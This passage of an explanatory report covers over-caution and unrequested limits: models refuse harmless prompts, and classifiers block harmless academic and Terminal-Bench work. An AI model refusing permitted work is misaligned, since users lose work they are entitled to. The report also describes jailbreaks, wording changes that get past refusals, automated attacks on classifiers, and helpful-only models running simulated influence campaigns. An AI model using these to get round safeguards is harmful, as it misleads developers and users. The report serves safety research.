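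Bianchi and colleagues measured both in a 2023 experiment. They adapted their safety prompts from questions that Anthropic's crowdworkers had written to provoke a model into bad behaviour. They had GPT-3.5 turn 2,000 of these questions into instructions and write safe answers, which they reviewed by hand.

The researchers read the answers that the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained without safety examples gave to 50 malicious instructions, and judged 44 of them unsafe. The paper's introduction understates the problem when it says that such models "occasionally" respond to unsafe queries. Harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce them substantially. Even the model trained with 2,000 stayed within half a point of the original on three standard tests.

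The drawback was over-caution on harmless prompts. With 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of the data, the model responded over-cautiously to more than half of the 50 harmless prompts. Some of these prompts used figures of speech, such as killing time, and some were nonsense, such as asking why black olives are weaker than men. The sample is too small to give a precise rate.

Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their data had too few examples of harmless prompts that sound harmful. A model that has only seen the word "kill" in prompts it was trained to refuse may also refuse a question about killing weeds. Olmo 3's results suggest that the share of safety data matters less than its content. Safety prompts made up 10.3% of the data in Instruct's preference tuning, slightly more than in the training data of the LLaMA model that over-refused badly, yet Olmo 3 Instruct answered nearly all of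 WildJailbreak's harmless prompts afterwards. The two projects used different models and training methods, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The wording of the examples mattered too. A model trained on the original questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with malicious instructions more often than one trained on the rewritten instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide..."), because it had learned to refuse questions better than instructions. The models' stated opinions also differed from their behaviour. Even the model without safety data disagreed when asked whether violence against women is a migrants' issue, but the models could still produce unsafe text when told to write a reason why it is.

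### Taking the refusals out

A developer who wants a helpful-only model has to deal with the many refusals in public training data that nobody labelled as safety data. Ko, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Building Helpful-Only Large Language Models*, ran a classifier over WildChat, a large public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. It flagged about 42% of the 1.96 million replies as refusals. Many of these probably had nothing to do with harm, since the classifier also counted replies where ChatGPT said it couldn't do the task. WildChat is also the largest source of ordinary chat prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct. Ai2 removed conversations tagged as unsafe and replaced older answers, but some refusals may remain in Olmo 3's training data outside the three safety collections.

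Ko and colleagues wanted a helpful-only model to judge other models' answers against a written policy, as such a model did in Constitutional AI. In their example, a user asks which chemicals are in bombs, and the policy allows information about dangerous substances if it is likely to be available on the web. An ordinary assistant judged the answer harmful despite the policy, while the helpful-only model applied the policy as written.

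Refusal-Avoidant Instruction Learning changes the training data but not the training procedure. It filters refusals out of the example answers and arranges the preference pairs so that a refusal is never the preferred answer. The researchers trained a helpful-only version of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on the filtered data and a comparison version on the original data. On four sets of harmful or harmful-sounding prompts, the helpful-only version refused 15% of the time and the comparison version 53%. General ability stayed about the same, with small gains on some tests and small losses on others.

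For comparison, the researchers further trained the ordinary version on a public set of harmful examples. Its refusal rate fell to 22%, but its score on school mathematics problems dropped from 63% to 23%. OpenAI's anti-refusal training of gpt-oss caused no similar drop in benchmark scores, so the drop here probably came from this particular method and data.

To test judgement, Ko and colleagues asked models to pick the more helpful answer in each of 196 pairs, where the more helpful answer was harmful and the other was safe. The helpful-only model was right 70% of the time, the ordinary version 30% and OpenAI's GPT-4o 19%. Guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary models were systematically choosing the safer answer even when asked for the more helpful one. Across all the versions tested, those that refused less judged better. However, because the harmful answer was always correct, a model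 that always preferred harmful answers would have scored 100%. The test also cannot show whether the helpful-only model would apply a strict policy as faithfully as a lenient one.

The method also makes the model less honest about what it doesn't know. The filter removes admissions of ignorance along with refusals to help with crimes, because it cannot distinguish between them. On a set of difficult factual questions, the ordinary version attempted 80% and the helpful-only version nearly 98%. Ko and colleagues found that both were right on just under 5% of the questions they attempted, and conclude that fewer refusals need not make a model less accurate. But because the helpful-only model attempted more questions, it gave wrong answers to 93% of the whole set, compared with 76% for the ordinary version. Someone using such a model to test an AI system's knowledge of a dangerous subject would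 have to separate real knowledge from confident guesses.

### What outsiders can check

Bianchi and colleagues built their own dataset partly because the makers of ChatGPT and Llama 2 had not released theirs, so nobody else could study how safety training affected those models. Olmo 3 makes such studies possible. Ai2 offers the larger Think model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, under a permissive licence. It also offers the version after preference tuning, *Olmo 3 32B Think DPO*, with links to the training code. A researcher could repeat a training step without the three safety collections and compare the results. Repeating every step from the base model onward without them would produce something close to a helpful-only Olmo.

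Outsiders can also compare the tests with the training data. Ai2 removed training examples that shared long runs of text with test prompts, but other prompts in the same style remained in the training data. Scores on the WildJailbreak and WildGuard tests may therefore overstate how well the models resist unfamiliar jailbreaks. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (July 2026) argues that independent scrutiny of this kind requires fully open models.

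Outsiders cannot examine every part of the process. The team chose its final models partly through what it calls "vibe tests", in which people question a model and judge its answers informally. More importantly, much of Olmo 3's safety behaviour came from other companies' models. DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 supplied example answers or judgements. Anyone can read the refusals that Olmo 3 learned from, but the developers of those three models have not published the data that taught the models when to refuse.

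Frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models, cannot rely on a stronger outside model for examples of what to refuse, so they have to decide this themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have described training on written policies for this purpose. Olmo 3's recipe has no comparable document. It also puts its labelled safety data into the first two steps, whereas Constitutional AI relied on reinforcement learning for much of its effect. Large laboratories keep most of their recipes secret, so outsiders cannot tell how far these differences extend.

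The balance between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may also differ in much larger models. A member of the Olmo team reported in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that neither was enough alone "at these intermediate model scales". In October 2026 Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, open software for training large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The software could make open experiments on safety training possible at larger sizes.

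## GPT-5: from refusing requests to limiting answers

OpenAI has written policies on what its models may and may not do, and it trains its reasoning models to think through them before answering. Until 2025, this training mostly taught models which requests to refuse. With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI began training models on how much an answer may contain, so that they can partly help with borderline requests. OpenAI calls this safe-completion training.

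### A question about fireworks

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* opens with a user who asks ChatGPT for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user might be preparing for the Fourth of July, doing a school project or building explosives. Such a question is dual-use, meaning the answer could serve harmless or harmful purposes and the wording doesn't reveal which the user intends. Dual-use questions are especially common in biology and cybersecurity.

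A model with refusal training either complies fully or refuses, depending on whether it judges a question to be innocent or sinister. When the same question could come from a would-be bomber or from someone with a faulty firework display, a wrong judgment either gives the bomber complete instructions or denies the other person help.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's post, shows that a change of wording can be enough to make OpenAI's o3 refuse a request it would otherwise answer. The paper describes two prompts that asked o3 for the same technical details about setting off a firework composition. The first read like an engineering exercise, and o3 supplied the details. The second began by asking how to light the material from a distance, and o3 replied with a one-line refusal. The information would have been equally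 dangerous in both cases, and anyone refused with the second wording could have tried the first.

Better judgement of intent would help only partly, because a single message often contains no evidence of intent. Policy writers face the same problem. They can ban all virology questions, which blocks students and researchers, or allow them and accept that some full answers will be dangerous.

### How o1 and o3 learned to consult a policy

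o3's mistake is more interesting because o3 had learned to do more than react to alarming words. OpenAI had trained it, and o1 before it, with a method called deliberative alignment. Like Olmo 3 Think, both are reasoning models, and deliberative alignment teaches them to use their chain of thought, the notes they write before answering, to work out what the safety policy requires.

In the procedure Yuan and colleagues summarise, each training prompt belongs to a safety category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a written specification of which answers are safe. The researchers add the specification to the prompt, instruct a reasoning model to consult it, and record the model's notes and answer. A second model, also given the specification, filters out examples with unsafe answers. The researchers then remove the specification and fine-tune a model on the original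 prompt, the notes and the answer. Since the notes refer to the specification, the new model learns to recall the rules and reason from them when they are not in the prompt.

Constitutional AI likewise removed its instructions before fine-tuning. Because the policy is in the prompt, the model that writes the examples doesn't need to have learned to refuse, so a helpful-only model could write them.

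The next stage is reinforcement learning. For o1 and o3, the reward in this stage depended on whether the model refused correctly, so its reasoning about the policy still ended in a choice between complying and refusing.

OpenAI published parts of o3's notes on the two fireworks prompts. For the more suspicious wording, o3 cited a rule against instructions that help people make or use weapons and concluded that it had to refuse. In the published notes on the other wording, it treated the request as a technical calculation and mentioned no rule. A model that has learned a policy well can still fail to apply it if nothing in the prompt cues it.

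### Three kinds of answer

Safe-completion training keeps the supervised stage of deliberative alignment but changes the instruction. The model that writes the examples no longer decides whether to comply or refuse. It chooses among three kinds of answer:

- **A direct answer**, which deals with the whole question, when the request is harmless.
- **A safe completion**, which gives general guidance but no operational detail, when the policy restricts the subject without forbidding it.
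- **A refusal with redirection**, which declines politely, gives a short reason and suggests something else, when no part of the request is safe to fulfil.

In one of OpenAI's training examples, a user asks whether they could pay for some gum and walk out of a shop with earbuds hidden in their bag. The notes describe this as a request for help with theft and outline a reply. In the answer, the assistant declines, points out that shoplifting can have serious consequences, and recommends saving up for the earbuds.

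GPT-5's answer to the fireworks question is harder to classify. It apologized and declined to give specifications, then recommended following the relevant safety standards, getting data from the manufacturer and working under a licensed professional. It also offered to draft a list of questions for a supplier. A hobbyist would make some progress with this answer, but more slowly than with o3's.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit wrongdoing. Under the old version, a model refused if the prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so. Yuan and colleagues consider that appropriate for early models without reasoning, such as GPT-4 at its launch in 2023. The new policy limits answers that provide "meaningful facilitation", which means making the harmful act materially easier. Step-by-step guidance and troubleshooting can count as meaningful facilitation,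 while a general summary usually does not. A model may therefore describe common car theft methods in broad terms, but not in enough detail for someone to steal a car.

Intent still matters when the user states it. If a user writes that they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to provide even information that the policy would otherwise allow.

These changes combine two ideas that a developer could adopt separately. The first is to partly answer some requests that a model would previously have refused or answered in full. The second is to write better refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) pursues only the second, making refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

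Partial answers also make dangerous capabilities harder to measure. A tester can usually recognise a refusal and count it separately from a wrong answer. But a general reply to a biology question could come from a model trained to leave out the details or from one that lacks the knowledge to provide them. A low refusal rate is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that a test has shown everything a model can do.

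### How the reward works

Safe-completion training differs most from deliberative alignment in the reinforcement stage. For each safety-related prompt, the model writes answers, and two reward models score each one between 0 and 1.

The safety score, s, measures how well the answer keeps to the policy. An answer that complies perfectly gets 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a minor or borderline violation gets something in between. The helpfulness score, h, is high if the answer does what the user asked. It can also be high if the answer serves the user's underlying goals in some other way, for example through a well-explained refusal with useful alternatives. Yuan and colleagues call these direct and indirect helpfulness. The final reward for answer i is the product of its two scores:

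r_i = h_i × s_i

Suppose the model writes three answers to the fireworks question and they get the following scores, which are invented for illustration.

| Candidate answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (h × s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical instructions | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| General guidance, with advice on where to get the specifications | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| One-line refusal | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

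Training makes the second answer more likely, because its reward is more than six times that of either alternative. If the reward were instead the average of the two scores, the full instructions would tie with the one-line refusal at 0.525, getting substantial credit for usefulness despite being dangerous. Multiplying the scores prevents this, because a safety score of 0 makes the reward 0 however helpful the answer is.

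For a harmless question, every reasonable answer has a safety score near 1, so the reward is about equal to helpfulness and the fullest answer gets the highest reward. If a user asks for help with a murder, any real assistance brings the safety score close to 0, so the model can get a good reward only through indirect helpfulness, which means refusing, explaining why, and offering a better alternative.

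The formula can reward a small policy violation, although Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as being as helpful as possible while strictly keeping to the policy. For example, a fourth answer could add one forbidden detail to the general guidance, raising helpfulness from 0.60 to 0.80 and lowering safety from 1.00 to 0.80. Its reward would be 0.64, compared with 0.60 for the compliant answer. If the same detail lowered the safety score to 0.70, the reward would be 0.56 and the compliant answer would score higher. How firmly the model keeps to the policy therefore depends on how steeply the safety model penalises small violations.

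Both reward models receive only the prompt and the final answer, so this reward does not directly penalise anything the model writes in its notes.

### Testing the method

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. For the controlled experiment, they trained two models in a setup like that of o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. One got refusal training and the other safe-completion training, but both had the same architecture, pre-training data and amount of safety training. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. These models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so safety training alone can't explain every difference between them.

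The main test used about 9,000 anonymised, safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Two thirds concerned illicit wrongdoing, and the rest were about hate, sexual content and sensitive information. Each model answered every prompt four times.

OpenAI's own automated graders produced the results. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious and judged whether each answer was safe under OpenAI's policy. It then rated the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4, with 1 for a bare refusal and 4 for a full answer.

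In the controlled experiment, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. Its helpfulness score was slightly higher on benign and dual-use prompts and more than a point higher on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was more helpful than o3 in all three groups, and its safety rate was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones.

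Much of the large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts probably comes from replacing one-line refusals with fuller ones. On this scale, an answer can earn a 2 for educating the user about safety and a 3 for offering suitable alternatives. Safe-completion training rewards such answers, so the graders were partly checking whether the model had learned what OpenAI had trained it to do. The helpfulness averages also leave out unsafe answers, so when o3 gave complete instructions for something dangerous, the answer lowered its safety score but didn't raise its helpfulness score.

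The one setback in the controlled experiment was that the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal model on malicious prompts about wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor. A reward that can favour small violations might produce this pattern, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

### How bad the remaining failures were

To measure severity, OpenAI had a reasoning model rate answers as negligible, low, moderate or high in harm. The model based its ratings on how bad the harm could be and how likely it was, without access to the content policy. In both pairs, among answers already marked unsafe, those from the safe-completion model were generally rated less harmful than those from the refusal-trained model.

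The clearest figures come from a test on 620 biology prompts. Most of the prompts could help someone cause biological harm if a model answered them in full detail, and some were harmless but looked dangerous. The grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderate or high in harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave unsafe answers less often. In the controlled pair, the two models were equally safe on the biology prompts, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

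One would expect this from a model that has learned to leave out operational detail. If it misjudges a harmful request as safe, it may still omit some of that detail, whereas a refusal-trained model that makes the same mistake answers in full.

### What outside reviewers thought

OpenAI also recruited outside reviewers to check the automated results. They compared pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, and three to five people judged each pair independently. The reviewers did not know which model had written which answer, and they applied their own idea of safety because OpenAI did not show them its policy.

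| Model | Answers rated safe | Comparisons won on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled experiment, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. In the controlled experiment, reviewers also gave the safe-completion model the lowest safety rating a third less often. GPT-5 Thinking received that rating half as often as o3. When reviewers weighed safety and helpfulness together, they preferred the safe-completion models.

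These judgements are better evidence than the automated scores because they don't depend on OpenAI's policy or graders, although OpenAI chose the reviewers and designed the questions. The gap in helpfulness was almost the same in both pairs, which suggests that most of it came from safe-completion training rather than GPT-5's other improvements. The gap in safety was three points in the controlled pair and five between o3 and GPT-5, so those other improvements may account for some of GPT-5's extra safety. Reviewers still judged about one in ten of GPT-5 Thinking's answers unsafe.

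The faster version of GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o for most everyday questions, had more mixed results. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports significant improvements over GPT-4o on violent and non-violent wrongdoing, which the company credits to safe-completion training. But the new model did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual answers and considered the violations minor. The model scored about the same as GPT-4o on a set of known jailbreaks. Language models graded all of these tests too.

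### The Model Spec

OpenAI keeps the detailed policies that its graders apply internal. Its main public account of how its models should behave is the *Model Spec* (2025), which covers the models behind its products, including those that developers use through its programming interface.

The chain of command, a central part of the Model Spec, determines whose instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that only the Spec can give instructions at the highest level, called root. Users can explicitly override user-level principles. Guidelines are weaker, since context alone can outweigh them.

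OpenAI published a major revision of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The revised Spec is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises minimising harm as respecting firm safety boundaries and taking account of the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. This value extends the approach of GPT-5's training, which already took account of what an answer would enable, to models that book, buy or run things on a user's behalf.

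The revision removed most of the detailed guidance on style and added a section on human oversight, under which a model should remain correctable and not evade monitoring or shutdown. Mowshowitz found the red lines, the Spec's most basic prohibitions, unchanged and considered the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz also noted that it still relies on principles and rules of action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasizes character.

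Mowshowitz's main criticism was that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. This matters especially for dual-use requests. Few people need an example to see that a model should refuse to help with a bombing, but it is hard to decide from a general principle how much to tell someone about lighting fireworks.

The Spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect" it, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* presented OpenAI's set of tests for measuring how closely models follow the Spec.

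### From GPT-5 to GPT-6

OpenAI still uses the term "safe completion" when it reports safety results. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) uses the "safe completion rate" as its main measure on difficult conversations based on real use. This is the share of cases in which the model's answer and actions stay within OpenAI's policies. OpenAI ran these tests without system-level safeguards, so the scores reflect the model's own behaviour.

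GPT-6 Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across these evaluations. A response can count towards the safe completion rate without being helpful, so OpenAI also compared models on both how safely they handled harmful requests and how helpful they were on legitimate ones. Astra improved on GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 in both respects, and it was less likely to add excessive or judgemental warnings.

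These results can't measure OpenAI's progress since GPT-5. The company builds the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable because the policies, graders and test questions keep changing. Scores also depend on how much a model reasons. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it runs safety tests at the deployed models' lowest reasoning setting because that covers most use. This is a demanding test for models that learn to apply policy by reasoning about it.

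The tests now cover more than single answers. Some check what the model does when it can act through other software. Others use conversations about self-harm or violence in which a harmful purpose becomes clear only from the whole exchange. OpenAI also trained Astra to apply stricter limits to users it believes are under 18, and to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. GPT-5's training had shifted the focus from the person asking to the content of the answer. With GPT-6, the permitted content again depends partly on who is asking, but OpenAI now judges that from more evidence than the wording of one prompt.

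Outside testing of the next version showed that a model's trained refusals can also get worse. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release on 17 November 2026. The variants shared the same underlying model but had different safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with the separate biology classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. Comparable early versions of previous models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused more often.

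SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so someone testing only the finished product would have missed the fault in the underlying model.

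## Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1: one model with several levels of safeguards

In SecureBio's tests, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused, while the variants with full production safeguards refused every time. Trained refusals and system-level safeguards are separate layers, and a developer can change one without changing the other. Anthropic used this separation when it released one new model under two names on 1 September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has classifiers that block or reroute risky requests about biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is for vetted customers, who get looser limits in those fields.

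Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 share the same weights, so any difference in how they behave comes from the safeguards Anthropic has put around them. Anthropic also has a helpful-only variant with different weights, which it uses for tests and does not sell.

### Two meanings of "no safeguards"

The system card for the 5.1 models is confusing about Mythos's safeguards. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards" when explaining which versions it chose to test. But the card's opening summary describes Mythos as having "more permissive safeguards" than Fable, and the model refused 90.3% of malicious coding requests in a later test. Someone who read only the first statement would conclude that Anthropic sells a helpful-only model to approved customers.

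The statements are compatible if "safeguards" has two meanings. In the narrow sense, safeguards are protections around a finished model, such as classifiers. When Anthropic tests Mythos 5.1 with the classifiers off, the model has no safeguards in this sense, but its refusals remain because they are trained into the weights. In the broad sense, safeguards also include harmlessness training, and only the helpful-only variant has none. The card uses the broad sense for the helpful-only version and the narrow sense for Mythos in the next paragraph.

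Paying customers do not get Mythos without safeguards in either sense. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program relaxes certain limits on biology for approved customers. A separate Cyber Verification Program does the same for security work, but it did not yet cover Mythos 5.1 at launch. Anthropic chose better words for the first pair, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, when it said Mythos 5 had the "relevant safeguards lifted". DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* likewise described Mythos 5 as fine-tuned for alignment but not designed to be safe for general use.

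| Version | Refusals learned in training | Biology and cyber classifiers | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only variant | Removed or reduced | None | Anthropic and testers it chooses |
| Mythos 5.1 in tests of cyber ability | Present | Off | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5.1 as sold | Present | Looser in the customer's approved field | Vetted people and organisations |
| Fable 5.1 | Present | On | Anyone |

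Even the helpful-only variant is not entirely helpful-only. Anthropic describes it in one place as having its harmlessness safeguards removed and in another as having "reduced harmlessness training". It still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks.

### Which version Anthropic used for each test

For its biology and chemistry tests, Anthropic relied heavily on an earlier helpful-only snapshot, because refusals would have lowered the scores. Most participants in the human tests used this snapshot, and several of the automated scores on known biological weapons came from it. According to a general note in the same chapter, every test used the final Mythos 5.1, but that cannot be literally true of the tests that used the snapshot. Anthropic did use the final Mythos 5.1 for the automated tests on novel weapons, which involve predicting and designing biological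 sequences.

The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen, where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. Among the experts who worked with the model, two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, a third gave it 0 out of 4 for usefulness, and the biologists' median rating was 2. Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one.

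A helpful-only model can be more willing to answer than the released model but also somewhat less reliable, so its score is not a clean upper limit on what the released model knows. Reviewers of Anthropic's helpful-only model caught errors of scale by a factor of ten or more, and doses and yields that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic saw some of the same faults in the ordinary model but thinks they may be more pronounced in the helpful-only one. Ko and colleagues found something similar in their helpful-only Llama, which answered more questions it should have left alone.

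Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1's cybersecurity abilities with the classifiers off but the trained refusals in place. In one test, the model had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, while Claude Opus 5, a less powerful model, succeeded in 131. Refusals could explain at most five of Mythos 5.1's failures, so a helpful-only version could hardly have done better on this test.

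Another test, ExploitBench, awards up to 16 points for progress towards taking over Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 with a single attempt and 12.61 when the test software prompted it to continue after it had stopped early. Giving up early, like refusal, can therefore make a model look less capable than it is.

The model refuses nine in ten malicious coding requests, but it attacks the Firefox browser 250 times in a test without objecting. The malicious requests are for malware, tools to overload websites and software for spying on people, and their wording makes the purpose fairly plain, whereas the Firefox test looks like a security exercise. Trained refusals depend on what a request looks like, which is part of the reason Anthropic adds classifiers.

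### Harmful requests and the system prompt

Anthropic also tested ordinary harmful requests with the classifiers off, but the names have different meanings in this part of the card. Where Anthropic distinguishes the two, "Mythos 5.1" is the model without a system prompt, as developers reach it through the API, and "Fable 5.1" is the same model with the system prompt used on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. Comparing them therefore measures the effect of the system prompt.

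The system prompt greatly reduced harmful responses to requests covering 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy in seven languages. Without it, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of the requests, the lowest rate among the five recent Claude models compared. With it, the rate rose to 99.53%, almost equal to the best model's. Refusals of harmless requests rose from zero to 0.34%.

Most of the gap between the bare model and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to give an injection dose but then described in detail how to make injecting safer. Anthropic's graders counted such answers as failures even when they discouraged drug use, so the 94.67% reflects strict grading.

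Longer conversations were harder for the model. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, it behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of cases without the claude.ai system prompt and 94% with it, though the margins of error are wide. Companies that build their own products on Claude do not automatically get this prompt, so their users may have noticeably weaker protection even though the model's weights are the same. Anthropic encourages these companies to write comparable instructions.

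Anthropic also gave the model control of a simulated computer and 112 harmful tasks, such as collecting data on people without permission. Mythos 5.1 refused 85.7% of them, the same as Mythos 5 and less than Opus 5's 93.8%.

### Influence campaigns with the refusals removed

All the models in the influence-campaign test were helpful-only variants. Anthropic sets two tiers for the risk of harmful manipulation. A model reaches the first if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure work in a campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. To reach the second, it must be able to run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit people's trust and change their beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

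The test gives the model simulated social media platforms and tools for creating accounts, posting and tracking results. The model has to run a campaign lasting several weeks while the simulation bans accounts and limits how often it can post. One scenario is a fake grassroots campaign to discourage a political candidate's supporters from voting. The other is a campaign to find and inflame divisions in a country's population. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels and reported the median score at the hardest level.

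| Helpful-only variant | Voter suppression (out of 32) | Domestic polarisation (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Anthropic called these Mythos 5.1 scores inconclusive because the test had become too easy and because Claude models simulated the targets.

The simulated targets are the much stronger reason, because the definition of the second tier includes effects on real people, such as trust in the model or a lasting change of belief, and a simulation can't establish those. A score near the maximum is hardly reassuring in itself, since it means the model did nearly everything the test could measure. The result supports the narrower conclusion that, without its refusals, the model can handle the organisational side of a campaign with few mistakes. Anthropic says it is strengthening its mitigations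 while it develops a more realistic test.

The versions with harmlessness training refused to take part in either scenario.

### How Fable reroutes a request

Fable's cyber safeguards work in two stages. First, a small program called a probe reads the model's activations, the numbers computed as it processes text, and flags traffic that seems to concern cybersecurity. Because the model produces these numbers anyway, the probe needs little extra computation and can screen all traffic. The flagged traffic then goes to a second language model trained as a classifier, and the results from the probe and the classifier together determine whether to block the conversation.

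On most of Anthropic's interfaces, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Unlike a refusal, rerouting can still get the user a good answer, though Opus 4.8 may refuse because of its own training. Either way, the user doesn't get the benefit of Fable 5.1's additional skill. In Anthropic's cyber tests, the classifiers fired so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, and Anthropic saw no point in reporting separate scores.

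To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and added attacks generated by automated systems. To test the classifiers, Anthropic instructs a helpful-only model to act as a human attacker and gives it a task, such as encrypting a victim's files, and up to 400 calls to the protected model. The attacker is notified when a request is blocked and can go back to an earlier point to try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5.

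Classifiers can miss misuse when each request looks innocent. Contracted testers found no universal jailbreak, but in four sessions they obtained an exploit by combining pieces of Fable's output with a weaker model's.

Anthropic can also replace classifiers faster than it can retrain a model. A jailbreak prompted US export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. When the models returned in July, Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

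Many users thought the returning model had become less intelligent. The developer paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, recounts that an outside benchmarking firm needed only a day to find the cause. The weights had not changed, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. (Fable 5 also had limits on help with developing AI models that took effect without notice to the user, as Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, pointed out.)

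### Harmless work that the classifiers block

Anthropic published scores for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 side by side when it released them. On Terminal-Bench, which tests models on tasks they carry out by typing commands, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1. A footnote attributes the gap to the cyber safeguards, although paddo stresses that the tasks have nothing to do with cybersecurity. Because both versions have the same weights, the comparison isolates the effect of the safeguards in a way that few others do.

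When a classifier reroutes a task to the fallback model, Opus 4.8, to prevent misuse by the user, it may also make that user more vulnerable to attacks by outsiders. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's attack tests ran on the fallback model.

How often the classifiers interrupt harmless work depends on what the user is working on. Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 that its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. In a small test on seconds0.pages.dev, the classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic multiple-choice questions put to Fable 5, or 36%. These figures can both be right, because most people's sessions never involve biology or security, whereas a student of a sensitive subject may run into the classifier constantly. The test covers one configuration at one point in time, as its write-up warns, and Anthropic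 can retune a classifier at any time without changing the model.

Fable 5.1 blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch, though still more than Opus 5. Anthropic accepts this in exchange for a wider safety margin on a more capable model. Fable 5.1 will now look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but the classifiers still block the same work on compiled programs, where attackers without the source would have to start. This rule will be wrong in some cases, since defenders also need to check software whose source they cannot see, but the material a user supplies is a reasonable basis for guessing whether they are a defender or an attacker.

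Biologists have complained about refusals. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports that Claude Opus once refused test questions about the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. In September the blog's author and a colleague, the molecular biologist Joshua Quick, gave several models a research question about saponin, a soap-like plant chemical. Laboratories use it with an enzyme to break open human cells in a patient's sample and destroy their DNA, which makes any microbial DNA easier to find.

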